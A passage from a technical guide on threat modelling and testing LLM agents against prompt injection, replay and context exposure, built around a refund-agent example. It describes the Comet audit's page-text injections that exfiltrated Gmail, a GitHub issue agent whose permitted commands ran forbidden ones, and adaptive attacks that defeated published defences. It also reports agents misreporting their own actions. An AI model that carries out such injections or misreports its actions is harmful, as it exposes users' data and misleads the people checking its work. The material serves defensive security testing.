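According to Schneider, STRIDE has no natural place for text that stays in the system and influences a later decision. It also treats the steps of an attack as separate threats, even though each step makes the next one possible. It works poorly when every step is a legitimate use of a working feature.

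The reply is that a data-flow model can include both state and time. Such diagrams already have a symbol for stored data, and a reviewer can draw the same component once for each session. The false rule about an extra €15 then becomes a single path through the refund agent:

customer's email → Monday's context → saved notes → context a week later → refund tool

On this path, STRIDE identifies tampering where the email changes the notes, and elevation of privilege where one customer's words affect another customer's refund. Schneider concedes that an attack like EchoLeak looks compliant when the reviewer applies STRIDE to each component, but not when the reviewer applies it to the attack path. His slides present the zones as an addition to STRIDE, which he still recommends for individual components.

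For replay, the diagram also needs to show the state of each confirmation, which can be *unused* or *used*. A legitimate refund changes the state from unused to used, and the claim is that a used confirmation cannot start a new payment. The tester checks this by putting a confirmation in the used state and trying to get another refund with it.

Following whole paths takes more work. The refund agent has seven trust boundaries, which allow 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ordered sequences of three different crossings. In most of these the crossings don't connect, and the reviewer can drop any that never reach an asset, but someone has to identify those sequences first.

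The dispute is therefore mostly about how people use STRIDE. Schneider is right that a part-by-part review can miss these attacks, but his evidence is EchoLeak and constructed scenarios. He reports no trial in his slides in which different teams reviewed the same system with and without the zones, so it is unclear how many more attacks his method would find.

Security agencies from five countries share his concern. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), they call traditional component-level analysis insufficient for agents and recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and its security extension, STPA-Sec. In STPA, an analyst works out when each command in a system would be unsafe to give, to withhold, or to give at the wrong time or in the wrong order. For the command "issue a refund", the analyst would quickly find a refund before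 the confirmation, a refund after a cancellation and a second refund on the same confirmation. STPA therefore covers replay failures that a search for hostile content can miss.

Once a path looks serious, Schneider draws it as an *attack tree*, with the attacker's goal at the top and the necessary steps below. The attacker must complete every step joined by AND, but only one of those joined by OR. The reviewer can also estimate how often each control fails. In his example, a classifier blocks about 85% of injections and a second guardrail about 70%. If the two fail independently, 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5% of injections get past both. But they may not be independent, since wording that gets past one may also get past the other. Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 15%. The tree is more reliable for finding a control that blocks several paths, such as a list of permitted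 destinations.

### What the official guidance asks of a reviewer

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced the joint guidance, which it co-wrote (CISA, 2026). Under the guidance, organisations should build threat models from current lists of threats, such as OWASP's and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They should then use the threat models to choose test scenarios, including unusual ones.

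The agencies recommend varying test conditions such as the agent's autonomy, its tools, the model, the presence of other agents and the timing. They suggest sampling several responses to the same prompt, because a single response may not show everything the agent might do. Red-team exercises should take place in a sandbox before deployment. Outsiders should regularly review the parts with high privileges, and the organisation should test its plan for responding to a compromised agent.

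Reviewers also have to check the evidence itself. The agencies want agents to have no write access to logs, and they recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs. Messages between components need freshness checks as well as integrity checks, because a replayed message would pass an integrity check.

One scenario in the guidance closely resembles that of the refund agent. A company adds an outside supplier's scheduling component to its customer support system and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on cached authorization decisions. The attacker can then reach account functions and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The shop can test for this caching problem by revoking a permission during a session and checking whether the next call that needs it still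 works.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that reads customers' addresses and pays out money does not really fit that description, even if a clerk confirms each refund. The reviewer should raise this before testing begins, because the shop might decide to have the agent only draft refunds and a clerk issue them.

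According to the agencies' guidance, agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and minor differences in wording can change the results. The agencies say such weaknesses can make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

The NSA's document on MCP is narrower and easier to turn into requests for evidence. A reviewer who follows it would ask for:

- an inventory of every MCP agent and tool, with versions, patch history and known problems;
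- a network scan for servers that lack a login, have known flaws, run without approval or have open connections to the internet;
- proof that each tool checks its arguments against expected ranges and the context in which it will use them;
- logs of every call, with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result.

The NSA also warns that a server's capabilities can often change after approval without the user's knowledge. To test this, the shop can change a tool's description in its test copy and see whether the harness requires a new approval.

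Both documents are useful for finding missing controls, but neither sets a pass mark. The reviewer and the owner have to agree on one for each claim before the tests begin.

### The Comet audit

Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026, describes tests from April 2025. Perplexity had hired the firm to examine the AI features of its Comet browser before launch. Comet's assistant could read the current page and the browsing history, and operate the browser much as a person would.

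The firm's threat model had two primary trust zones. The user's machine held the browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers hosted the chat and agent sessions. The testers then examined the tools that moved data between the zones, which fetched pages, controlled the browser and searched the history. This showed them where an attacker might take data from a site the user was logged in to.

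They found four injection techniques, which disguised a web page's text as:

- directions for summarising the page;
- a security check;
- instructions from the system;
- a request from the user.

The testers built five exploits from these techniques. Each began when the user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled and ended with the user's Gmail messages on the attacker's server. Every exploit combined three of the firm's four flow classes: INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT.

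All five exploits therefore broke the same claim, that summarising one website never sends out private data from another. They provide no information about replay or saved memory, which the published account doesn't mention testing.

One exploit worked only because its text contained typos. When the testers corrected them, the assistant recognised the text as fraudulent and ignored it. A tester who had tried only the corrected version would have recorded a pass, although the assistant was vulnerable.

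The account does not give the number of attempts, the success rates, or the browser and model versions. It reports no retest and refers readers to Perplexity's publications for the repairs. Perplexity's security lead says the work helped to close the gaps before launch, but this is a client's statement with no test results. The audit shows that outsiders could have stolen email through the version tested, but not how often the attacks would have worked or whether the repairs stopped them.

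The firm's recommendations include giving each agent only the permissions it needs, and keeping a library of injection techniques and regularly testing the system with it. Such a library would have let Perplexity check each new version against all five exploits, but the result with the typing errors suggests that the library should contain several wordings of each attack.

### The GitHub issue agent

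In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues tested a proprietary assistant that helps developers fix bugs on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They had access to the source code and attacked a copy in an isolated pre-production environment. Their paper appeared in 2026. The assistant worked in two phases, *localization* and *editing*:

1. A developer adds a tag to an issue, which is a public or private report of a problem.
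2. One or more agents read the issue, its comments and a copy of the code, and suggest where the fault is.
3. A majority vote or another model selects one suggestion, and the assistant posts it.
4. If the developer has enabled editing and adds another tag, one or more agents write code changes. A model selects one, and the developer reviews it.

The team considered two threat actors. A *contributor* can read the code and open issues but can't change the code, so a contributor's attack depends on a developer tagging the hostile issue. An *owner* can also change the code in a repository and plant hostile material there. Either could try to read or corrupt somebody else's code, or take over the computers that ran the assistant.

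A contributor could corrupt the assistant's suggestions by filing an issue that described an error that didn't match the code, because the assistant often treated the report as correct. It could even change its working copy of the code to match the false report, and its proposed fix then reflected those changes. If an attempt failed, the assistant's public replies contained enough detail for the attacker to improve the next one. An attacker could also practise on a private project first.

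The developer's review did not reliably prevent this. GitHub displays a formatted version of each issue, but the assistant received the raw text, including passages that the formatting hid. A developer could therefore read the whole issue on screen, see nothing suspicious and approve hostile instructions.

The most serious findings concerned a tool that ran commands on the host computer. It permitted only commands on a list and refused certain options, but some permitted commands had little-known features that could start other programs. Both threat actors could use these features to run their own code. The container should have isolated the assistant from other systems, but it allowed outbound connections and gave access to cloud storage. That storage held copies of other customers' code, so one hostile issue could expose unrelated projects.

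The team then asked the developers what protection they had relied on:

| What the developers relied on | What the test showed |
|---|---|
| A user who tags an issue consents to everything the agent does | The user may not be able to see the instructions |
| Lists of permitted and forbidden commands keep the tool safe | Permitted commands can run forbidden ones |
| Existing monitoring detects unusual activity | The activity came from a trusted internal service and raised no alarm |

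Stating these assumptions as claims would have made them easy to test. For example, comparing the screen with the assembled context disproves the claim that "the developer sees all the text that the agent receives".

Eykholt and colleagues reported the problems and recommended four kinds of repair: stronger isolation, access rules that consider the user and the task, checks on inputs and outputs, and logs of the agent's own steps. They report no retest, so it is unclear which repairs the developers made or whether those repairs worked. Formal reviews and strict coding standards didn't prevent these flaws, but two tests at one company are too few to establish how common they are.

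When the team tested the agent-building platform, they found a different way that context could be exposed. Files stayed in storage after a session ended, so one user could read material from another user's earlier session without any injection. A reviewer who tested only one session at a time would miss this.

Repairs can create new problems. In a separate analysis of OpenClaw, the team found permission rules at four levels with complicated rules of precedence. A user could easily misunderstand them and weaken a protection. A tester who adds a rule should therefore check how it interacts with existing ones.

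### The refund agent's test table

Before the tests, the shop puts a unique, harmless marker, such as an invented word, in each document and customer record. If a marker appears in the wrong context, the shop can tell which document or record it came from. This method can miss a summary that reveals the information but leaves out the marker.

| Claim | Path | Adversary | Precondition | Test | Expected safe result | Record to keep |
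|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ingress:** the refund tool pays only what a clerk has confirmed | Email to context to refund tool | Dishonest customer | An order without a confirmation | Replace the model with a fixed output that requests a refund | The tool refuses, and no money moves | Tool's decision, payment records |
| **Ingress:** one customer's statements never affect another's refund | Email to saved notes to later context | Dishonest customer | Empty notes; two customers with broken €40 kettles | Put a false refund rule in the first customer's email, then open the second case in a new session | The second case loads no note from the first, and the agent proposes €40 | Notes with their sources, second context |
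| **Replay:** one confirmation pays at most one refund | Refund tool to payment service | None | One confirmed refund | Cut the connection after the service pays but before it replies, then let the harness recover | Exactly one refund | Confirmation ID, idempotency keys, payment records |
| **Replay:** restoring a backup never revives a confirmation | Backup to confirmation records to refund tool | Someone with a copy of an old request | A backup from just before a refund | Restore the backup, then resend the request with a fresh token | No second refund | Confirmation records before and after, payment records |
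| **Replay:** a revoked permission stops the next call | Cached permission to refund tool | Someone who controls a compromised component | A session in progress and a confirmed refund | Revoke the agent's right to issue refunds, then request the refund | The tool refuses | Times of the revocation and the call, tool's decision |
| **Replay:** a lookup result counts only in the case that requested it | Order system to context | None, or a compromised supplier | Two open cases | Deliver one case's genuine result to the other | The harness rejects it, and no clerk receives a request to refund the wrong order | Delivery log with case and call IDs |
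| **Context exposure:** no staff-only document enters a customer's case | Knowledge base to context | Any customer | Markers in all documents | Ask questions that closely match the fraud rules; make a public document staff-only and ask about it immediately | No marker from a staff-only document in any context | Full contexts, permissions at the time |
| **Context exposure:** no case contains another customer's records | Cache or leftover files to context | None | Two customers with different markers | Ask the same question in both cases, one after the other | Each context contains only its own customer's marker | Both contexts, cache entries, remaining files |
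| **Context exposure:** the payment credential never enters the context | Error message to context | None | A dummy credential | Make the test payment service reject a request and return all of it | The model receives the error without the credential | Original error, resulting context |

The first test bypasses the model, as Mellafe Zuvic's experiment did, so that the request always reaches the refund tool. Separate tests with real emails can measure how often the model complies. Tests whose results vary more need more runs.

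A review that only imitated attackers would leave out the rows that have no adversary.

Suppose the timeout test produces two refunds because the harness creates a new idempotency key for each retry. As a stopgap, the shop can turn off automatic retries and have staff check doubtful payments. The longer-term fix is to calculate the key from the clerk's confirmation. The tester then repeats the timeout test and the backup test, since both depend on the confirmation records. The tester should also test the case of the customer with two broken kettles in one order, to check that the new key still allows both refunds.

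## What counts as evidence

If the shop's payment records contain two refunds for one confirmation, something has gone wrong. The records don't establish whether a customer could cause this on purpose, how often it would happen, or whether a new idempotency key has fixed it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Example | Evidence it requires | What falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
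| A path exists | Text from an email can reach another customer's case through the saved notes | Code, settings or a trace that connects the two ends | A diagram that nobody has compared with the running system |
| Someone can exploit it | A dishonest customer can use the notes to change another customer's refund | One complete run that uses only what this adversary can do and ends in a changed state, plus a control run | A model that says it will comply |
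| Exploitation succeeds at a certain rate | 12 of 100 such emails change a later refund | A fixed set of tasks and attacks, a count of every attempt, and a margin of error | A selection of successful runs |
| A repair closes it | Notes from one customer no longer reach another's case | A failure before the repair and none after it, new variants of the attack, and proof that normal work continues | One clean rerun of the original attack |

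A working exploit proves that the attack path it uses exists, but showing that a path exists isn't enough to prove that anyone can exploit it. For example, the advisory on MCP's TypeScript toolkit supports only the first claim in the table, while the published account of the Comet audit supports the first two.

### The record of a finding

Another tester should be able to repeat a failure from its record. For the refund agent, the record should contain:

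- the versions of the model, harness, tools and instructions, and the generation settings, such as how much randomness the model uses;
- the exact context sent to the model at each call, after the harness has assembled it;
- every tool call and result, in order and with times;
- the identities and permissions in force, with an identifier for each token but never the token itself;
- the state of the orders, notes, confirmations and payments before and after;
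- the number of attempts, including those that failed or produced an error;
- a clean control run, identical except that it leaves out the attack or fault.

An attack success rate needs to be reported with the agent software used as well as the model. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which describes a platform for attacking agents, reports that indirect attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 9.5% of the time with Claude Code's toolkit and 12.5% with OpenClaw.

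The exact context matters because a model can seem resistant when it has missed the hostile text. In the same tests, attacks on OSS-120B succeeded 30.9% of the time, about half the rate for the GPT models. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* attributes this to limits on the model's context, which caused it to miss planted content. With a larger context, attacks on it might succeed more often.

Some providers do not reveal all their generation settings. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), a test of customer service agents, kept the settings fixed for each model and logged those that the provider exposed. A tester can also record the date and time of each call, which helps if the provider later announces a change.

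The control run shows whether the attack caused the outcome. If the agent still proposes a €55 refund for a €40 kettle when the earlier email contains no false rule, the shop has a bug, but the test is not evidence of an injection.

### Canaries and independent checkers

The harmless markers in the shop's test documents are also called *canaries*. A random 12-letter canary has 26¹², or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶, possible values, so it is very unlikely to appear in a customer's case by accident. If it does, the marked document or something copied from it has almost certainly reached the context.

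The absence of a canary is much weaker evidence, because a summary or translation may drop it. The tester can also add an invented fact to each restricted document, such as an investigation limit of €83.17, which is more likely to survive. Each test run should use new canaries, since an old one may still be in a cache.

An *independent checker* is code that decides from the recorded state of the system whether a test produced a failure. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a widely used benchmark that relies on such checkers. It simulates an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking, each with tools and a state, such as the contents of a mailbox. A *user task* is a legitimate request, such as paying a bill, and an *injection task* is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark puts hostile text in data that the agent will read, and code then checks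 whether the agent completed each task.

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) describes AgentDojo as combining 97 user tasks with various injection tasks to make 629 security cases. The version also matters, because the original AgentDojo paper lists 27 injection tasks, but a study from November 2026 used 35 from a later version.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses AgentDojo because its fixed checks distinguish a real exploit from a hallucinated tool call. An agent can report a payment without calling the payment tool. Lan and colleagues found that an agent can also leak a secret while giving the user a harmless summary.

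Agents' reports of their own behaviour are unreliable evidence. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* relied on server logs because assistants had misreported their behaviour in two earlier tests. An agent's history can also be wrong. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) reports an attack in which a malicious code submission made a coding agent's history show a check that had never run. The agent judged the code safe and moved to merge it.

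A second model is a better judge than the agent under test, but an attack can fool it too. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that automated raters can be unreliable for this reason, and they checked all their own successful attacks by hand. Some claims still need judgement, such as whether a reply hints at a fraud rule. For these, the shop can have a model sort the replies and people review everything it flags, plus a random sample of the rest.

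The checker itself needs testing. The tester can make a forbidden refund by hand and confirm that the checker reports it, then confirm that it accepts a legitimate one.

### Keeping restricted material out of the logs

A full record of the context contains everything the model received, so each exposure that a test finds also puts restricted material in the log. In the test copy this does little harm, because the customers are invented and the credential is a dummy. Logs of real cases need more care:

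- **Credentials:** the harness removes them before it writes the log, since a later clean-up can miss a backup.
- **Documents:** the log stores each document's identifier and version in place of its text. An investigator with the right permissions can then rebuild the context from the original store, as long as the shop keeps old versions.
- **Emails and other free text:** the shop encrypts them, limits who can read them and sets a date for deletion. It can keep the link between a saved note and the email behind it for longer than the email itself.

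A hash lets an investigator confirm a value without storing it, but an ordinary hash can reveal a short value. There are only 20,000 possible refunds from €0.01 to €200.00, so anyone with the log could hash them all and find the match. A *keyed hash* prevents this by including a secret key, which the shop stores separately from the log.

The log also contains hostile text, so if the shop has an AI assistant summarise its logs, they become an ingress path to that assistant. After each test, the tester should search the logs for the dummy credential and the canaries, as with any other place where restricted material could end up.

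### The arithmetic of clean results

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability *p*, and a tester makes *n* independent attempts. The probability that none succeeds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true rate were higher than this, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of happening.

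| Attempts without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For large *n*, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Ten clean attempts are therefore very weak evidence of safety, and even 300 are compatible with a rate of just under 1%, which is still dangerous when a customer can send any number of emails.

The formula also requires independent attempts. If the tester turns off the model's randomness and sends the same email 300 times, the output will be nearly identical each time, so the 300 attempts provide little more evidence than one. If the tester sends 300 rewordings of the same trick, they are equivalent to some unknown number of independent attempts between 1 and 300.

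The most serious limitation is that the bound covers only the kinds of attack in the sample. A test with randomly chosen attacks estimates their average success rate, but an attacker looks for the attack with the highest rate. If one attack in 1,000 always works and the others never do, the average is 0.1%, yet an attacker who finds the one that works will succeed every time.

### Attackers who adapt

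An *adaptive* attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences this way in October 2025. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team used automated searches, attack models trained by trial and error, and a competition with more than 500 participants.

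Some of the defences target prompt injection, and others target *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules.

| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or marks in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for all three; fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two |
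| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100% for the first two; 96% for MetaSecAlign, up from 2% with fixed attacks |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden test that the attacker does not know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

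The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of scenarios, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. An automated test can therefore find no attacks where people would find some.

These rates don't predict what would happen to the shop, because the attackers had large computing budgets and, against the filters, also received the filter's confidence score, which a customer wouldn't see. The benchmarks differed, so the table can't rank the defences. But there was never good evidence for a defence whose rate went from 2% to 96%, and the original tests didn't reveal this.

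Later studies found the same pattern in newer agents. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) attacked seven agents on 1,024 tasks each. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. With revisions and up to 64 attempts per task, the attacks succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%.

Part of that increase could come from repetition alone. GPT-5.5 started at 0.49%, and at that rate at least one of 64 independent attempts would succeed on about 27% of tasks. The actual figure was 65.23%, so revising the attacks probably helped a lot. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives 73%, but the actual figure was 30.66%. Attempts on the same task are evidently far from independent, and on some tasks every attempt fails. A report should therefore state the number of attempts used to measure each rate.

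A reported attack success rate should also come with a definition of success. For Sonnet 5, the adapted attacks succeeded on 7.90% of tasks when the attacker wanted to change an application's state, and on 40.57% when the attacker only wanted to influence an answer. The first figure is more relevant to a refund, and the second to a false statement in a reply.

*AutoDojo* (2026) compared attack methods more fairly by giving each one the same budget. Against an undefended agent, its own method succeeded 52.4% of the time and the best earlier method 23.1%. Against Progent's policy checks, those rates fell to 7.7% and 5.1%. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, describe a shift from training models to refuse hostile instructions towards enforcing security outside the model. These results support that shift,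 but a 7.7% attack success rate is still too high for a control over payments.

### When more attacks give less protection

Developers often collect successful attacks and retrain the model to resist them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PIPETTE* that a large collection of such attacks can be misleading as evidence of thorough testing.

The researchers ran two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% of the tasks and produced 4,282 successful attacks, while PISmith succeeded on 68.75% and produced 7,132. The researchers then retrained a separate copy of the model on each set of attacks and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three attacks that were not part of the retraining. They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and with two retraining methods, one that rewarded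 the model for good outcomes and one that had it imitate safe behaviour.

The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, in which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the agent:

| Model and method | Retrained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Retrained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, reward | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |

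The most striking result is the 19 against 11, which Zorz (2026) also highlights in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. The larger collection did worse in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differ by only one or two tasks. Even for the largest difference, a rough 95% interval runs from about −1 to 41 percentage points if the runs are independent. The study is good evidence that a larger collection does not guarantee better protection, but weak evidence that it makes protection worse.

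The 40 tasks were also deliberately difficult. He and colleagues chose tasks in which simple attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B, partly because testing all 420 available tasks could have taken 209,160 runs for each agent. The rates therefore come from a stress test and do not estimate how often an attack would succeed on an ordinary task.

The researchers suspect that the attack tools found a few strategies and kept rewording them. To test this, they sorted the attacks by strategy and scored how well each tool's collection explained unfamiliar attacks, from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early. Their tool, PIPETTE-Red, earns an extra reward when an attack succeeds with a new strategy, and its score reached about 0.60.

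PIPETTE-Red's collection was the largest, with 8,299 attacks, and models retrained on it had the fewest hijacks in all four comparisons. Variety may matter more than size, but the researchers do not claim that it explains the whole difference. A language model assigned the strategy scores, and nobody had checked them against human judgement.

The complete PIPETTE method also changes how the model learns from the attacks. Adaptive searches of about 250 attempts per task succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks across three models. On Qwen3.6-27B, the stronger search's success rate fell from 70% to 5%. But the attacking model was small, and the searches had no instructions specific to PIPETTE. MELON did worse against an attacker who knew its design, and PIPETTE might too. The 0% came from one search on Llama-8B. With no successes in 40 tasks, the upper bound on the success rate is 7.2% even if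 those tasks were a random sample.

The study also retested Meta-SecAlign (listed as MetaSecAlign in the earlier table). A search method from Nasr and colleagues hijacked it in 5 of 40 tasks, far below the 96% they had reported. But the same search hijacked the undefended Llama-8B in only 7 of 40, so the attack was weak on this model with or without the defence, and the new result does not refute the old one.

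Retraining can also make an agent safer by making it less useful. Llama-8B completed 40.21% of ordinary tasks before retraining and only 15.46% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, so some of its apparent resistance may come from doing very little. A test of a repair therefore has to measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completes as well as how many attacks succeed.

### Changing one variable at a time

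When two agents use different models, tools and instructions, a difference between their rates could come from any of the three. An *isolated-variable* test changes one and holds the others constant. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), an October article in the trade publication eSecurity Planet, presents an adaptive, isolated-variable method from a study of 14 models.

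An attacker who adapts to each model sends each one a different text, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of the model. The tester can still hold the search constant by using the same goals, starting attacks, number of attempts, feedback and checker for every model.

*Divide and Inject* (2026) examines whether agents can reassemble a hostile instruction from fragments, and compares the fragmented attack with one that keeps the instruction whole. Both attacks use the same agents, tasks, goals, search budget, scoring and feedback. However, the whole-instruction attack also omits the filler text, so the comparison measures the combined effect of splitting the instruction and adding filler.

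Changing one variable at a time can also miss how variables interact. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, moving from the model developer's own toolkit to OpenClaw raised the success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 3 percentage points but lowered it for GPT-5.2 by 1.2 points. These differences are small and could be noise, but they illustrate why a result for one model may not apply to another.

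A study of 14 models also allows 91 pairwise comparisons (14 × 13 / 2). If all the models were equally vulnerable and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 4.5 pairs would appear to differ on average. Before using Salbego's results in a risk estimate, a reviewer should have the number of attempts per model, the budget for adaptation, the definition of success and the control runs. The reviewer should also know whether the author or their employer sells agents or defences. A commercial interest would make an independent repeat more valuable, though it wouldn't make the results wrong.

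### Rates and fixed checks

Testing a claim about a model's behaviour, such as "The model ignores instructions in customers' emails", can at most show how often it holds for the attacks tested. A single counterexample refutes a claim about fixed code, such as "The refund tool refuses any request that doesn't match a stored confirmation", even after a million successful refusals.

Code analysis can also support the second claim in a way that repeated tests can't. A reviewer can show that every route to the payment service passes through the comparison, and that the comparison rejects a request when a value is missing or malformed. Tests should then concentrate on unusual inputs, such as a negative amount, a different currency or a number one cent too high, because sending the same ordinary request 300 times would add almost no evidence.

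A clean run is weak evidence against timing errors, because two simultaneous requests can trigger an error that appears only once in thousands of runs. The reviewer should therefore examine how the database prevents both requests from using the same confirmation. This analysis applies only to the code and settings the reviewer read, so someone has to confirm that the running system uses them.

Some defences combine fixed code with a model's judgement. In CaMeL, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content. In tests by He and colleagues on Qwen3-4B, fixed attacks succeeded an average of 1.71% of the time against CaMeL, compared with 33.29% without a defence. They did not run their adaptive searches against CaMeL, so it still needs the kind of test that broke the 12 earlier defences. A reviewer can analyse the code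 that separates the two models, but has to measure how well the models plan and read.

### Severity, retesting and expiry

The severity of a finding depends on the harm, who can cause it and whether the shop can undo it. The shop can find a duplicate €40 refund in its payment records and may recover the money, but it can't make a customer forget the fraud rules after reading them. A low success rate should reduce severity only if something limits the number of attempts. The report should also separate severity from confidence, because a serious failure that occurred once may need more tests but should still get an immediate stopgap.

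The number of retests needed after a repair depends on how often the original attack worked. If the attack succeeded with probability *r* and the repair did nothing, *n* retests would still all be clean with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Bringing this below 5% takes six clean runs for an attack that worked 40% of the time and 59 for one that worked 5% of the time. This many clean runs only rules out a repair that had no effect. To show that the attack's success rate is now very low, the tester needs the larger samples in the table of upper bounds, as well as new attacks designed to get around the repair.

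Evidence expires when something it depends on changes:

| What changed | What the shop has to test again | What remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| The model or its settings | Every rate that depends on the model's behaviour | Checks in the refund tool, if its code is the same |
| Instructions or tool descriptions | Rates for tasks in which the model reads them | The same fixed checks |
| The refund tool or the payment service | Matching, retries and replay | Tests of who can search which documents |
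| Document permissions or search software | Context exposure | Payment tests |
| A new tool or source of text | The list of paths, and every claim that the new path affects | Claims about parts it cannot reach |
| A newly published kind of attack | Clean results from tests that did not include it | Failures that nobody has repaired |

A hosted model can change while keeping the same name. The shop can run a small fixed set of tests every week and investigate when the results shift. A stable result is only a sign that nothing obvious has changed, so it doesn't make the older evidence current again.

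Rerunning old attacks on a new model may not be enough either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. If the shop replaces a weak model with a stronger one, its old attacks will probably fail even if new ones would work.

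In tests for the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security firm Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent sessions up to the point of an injection and had the new model continue from there. The report advises caution in comparing models on the results, because a model can behave unexpectedly when it continues another model's session and because the attacking system had trained against Claude models.
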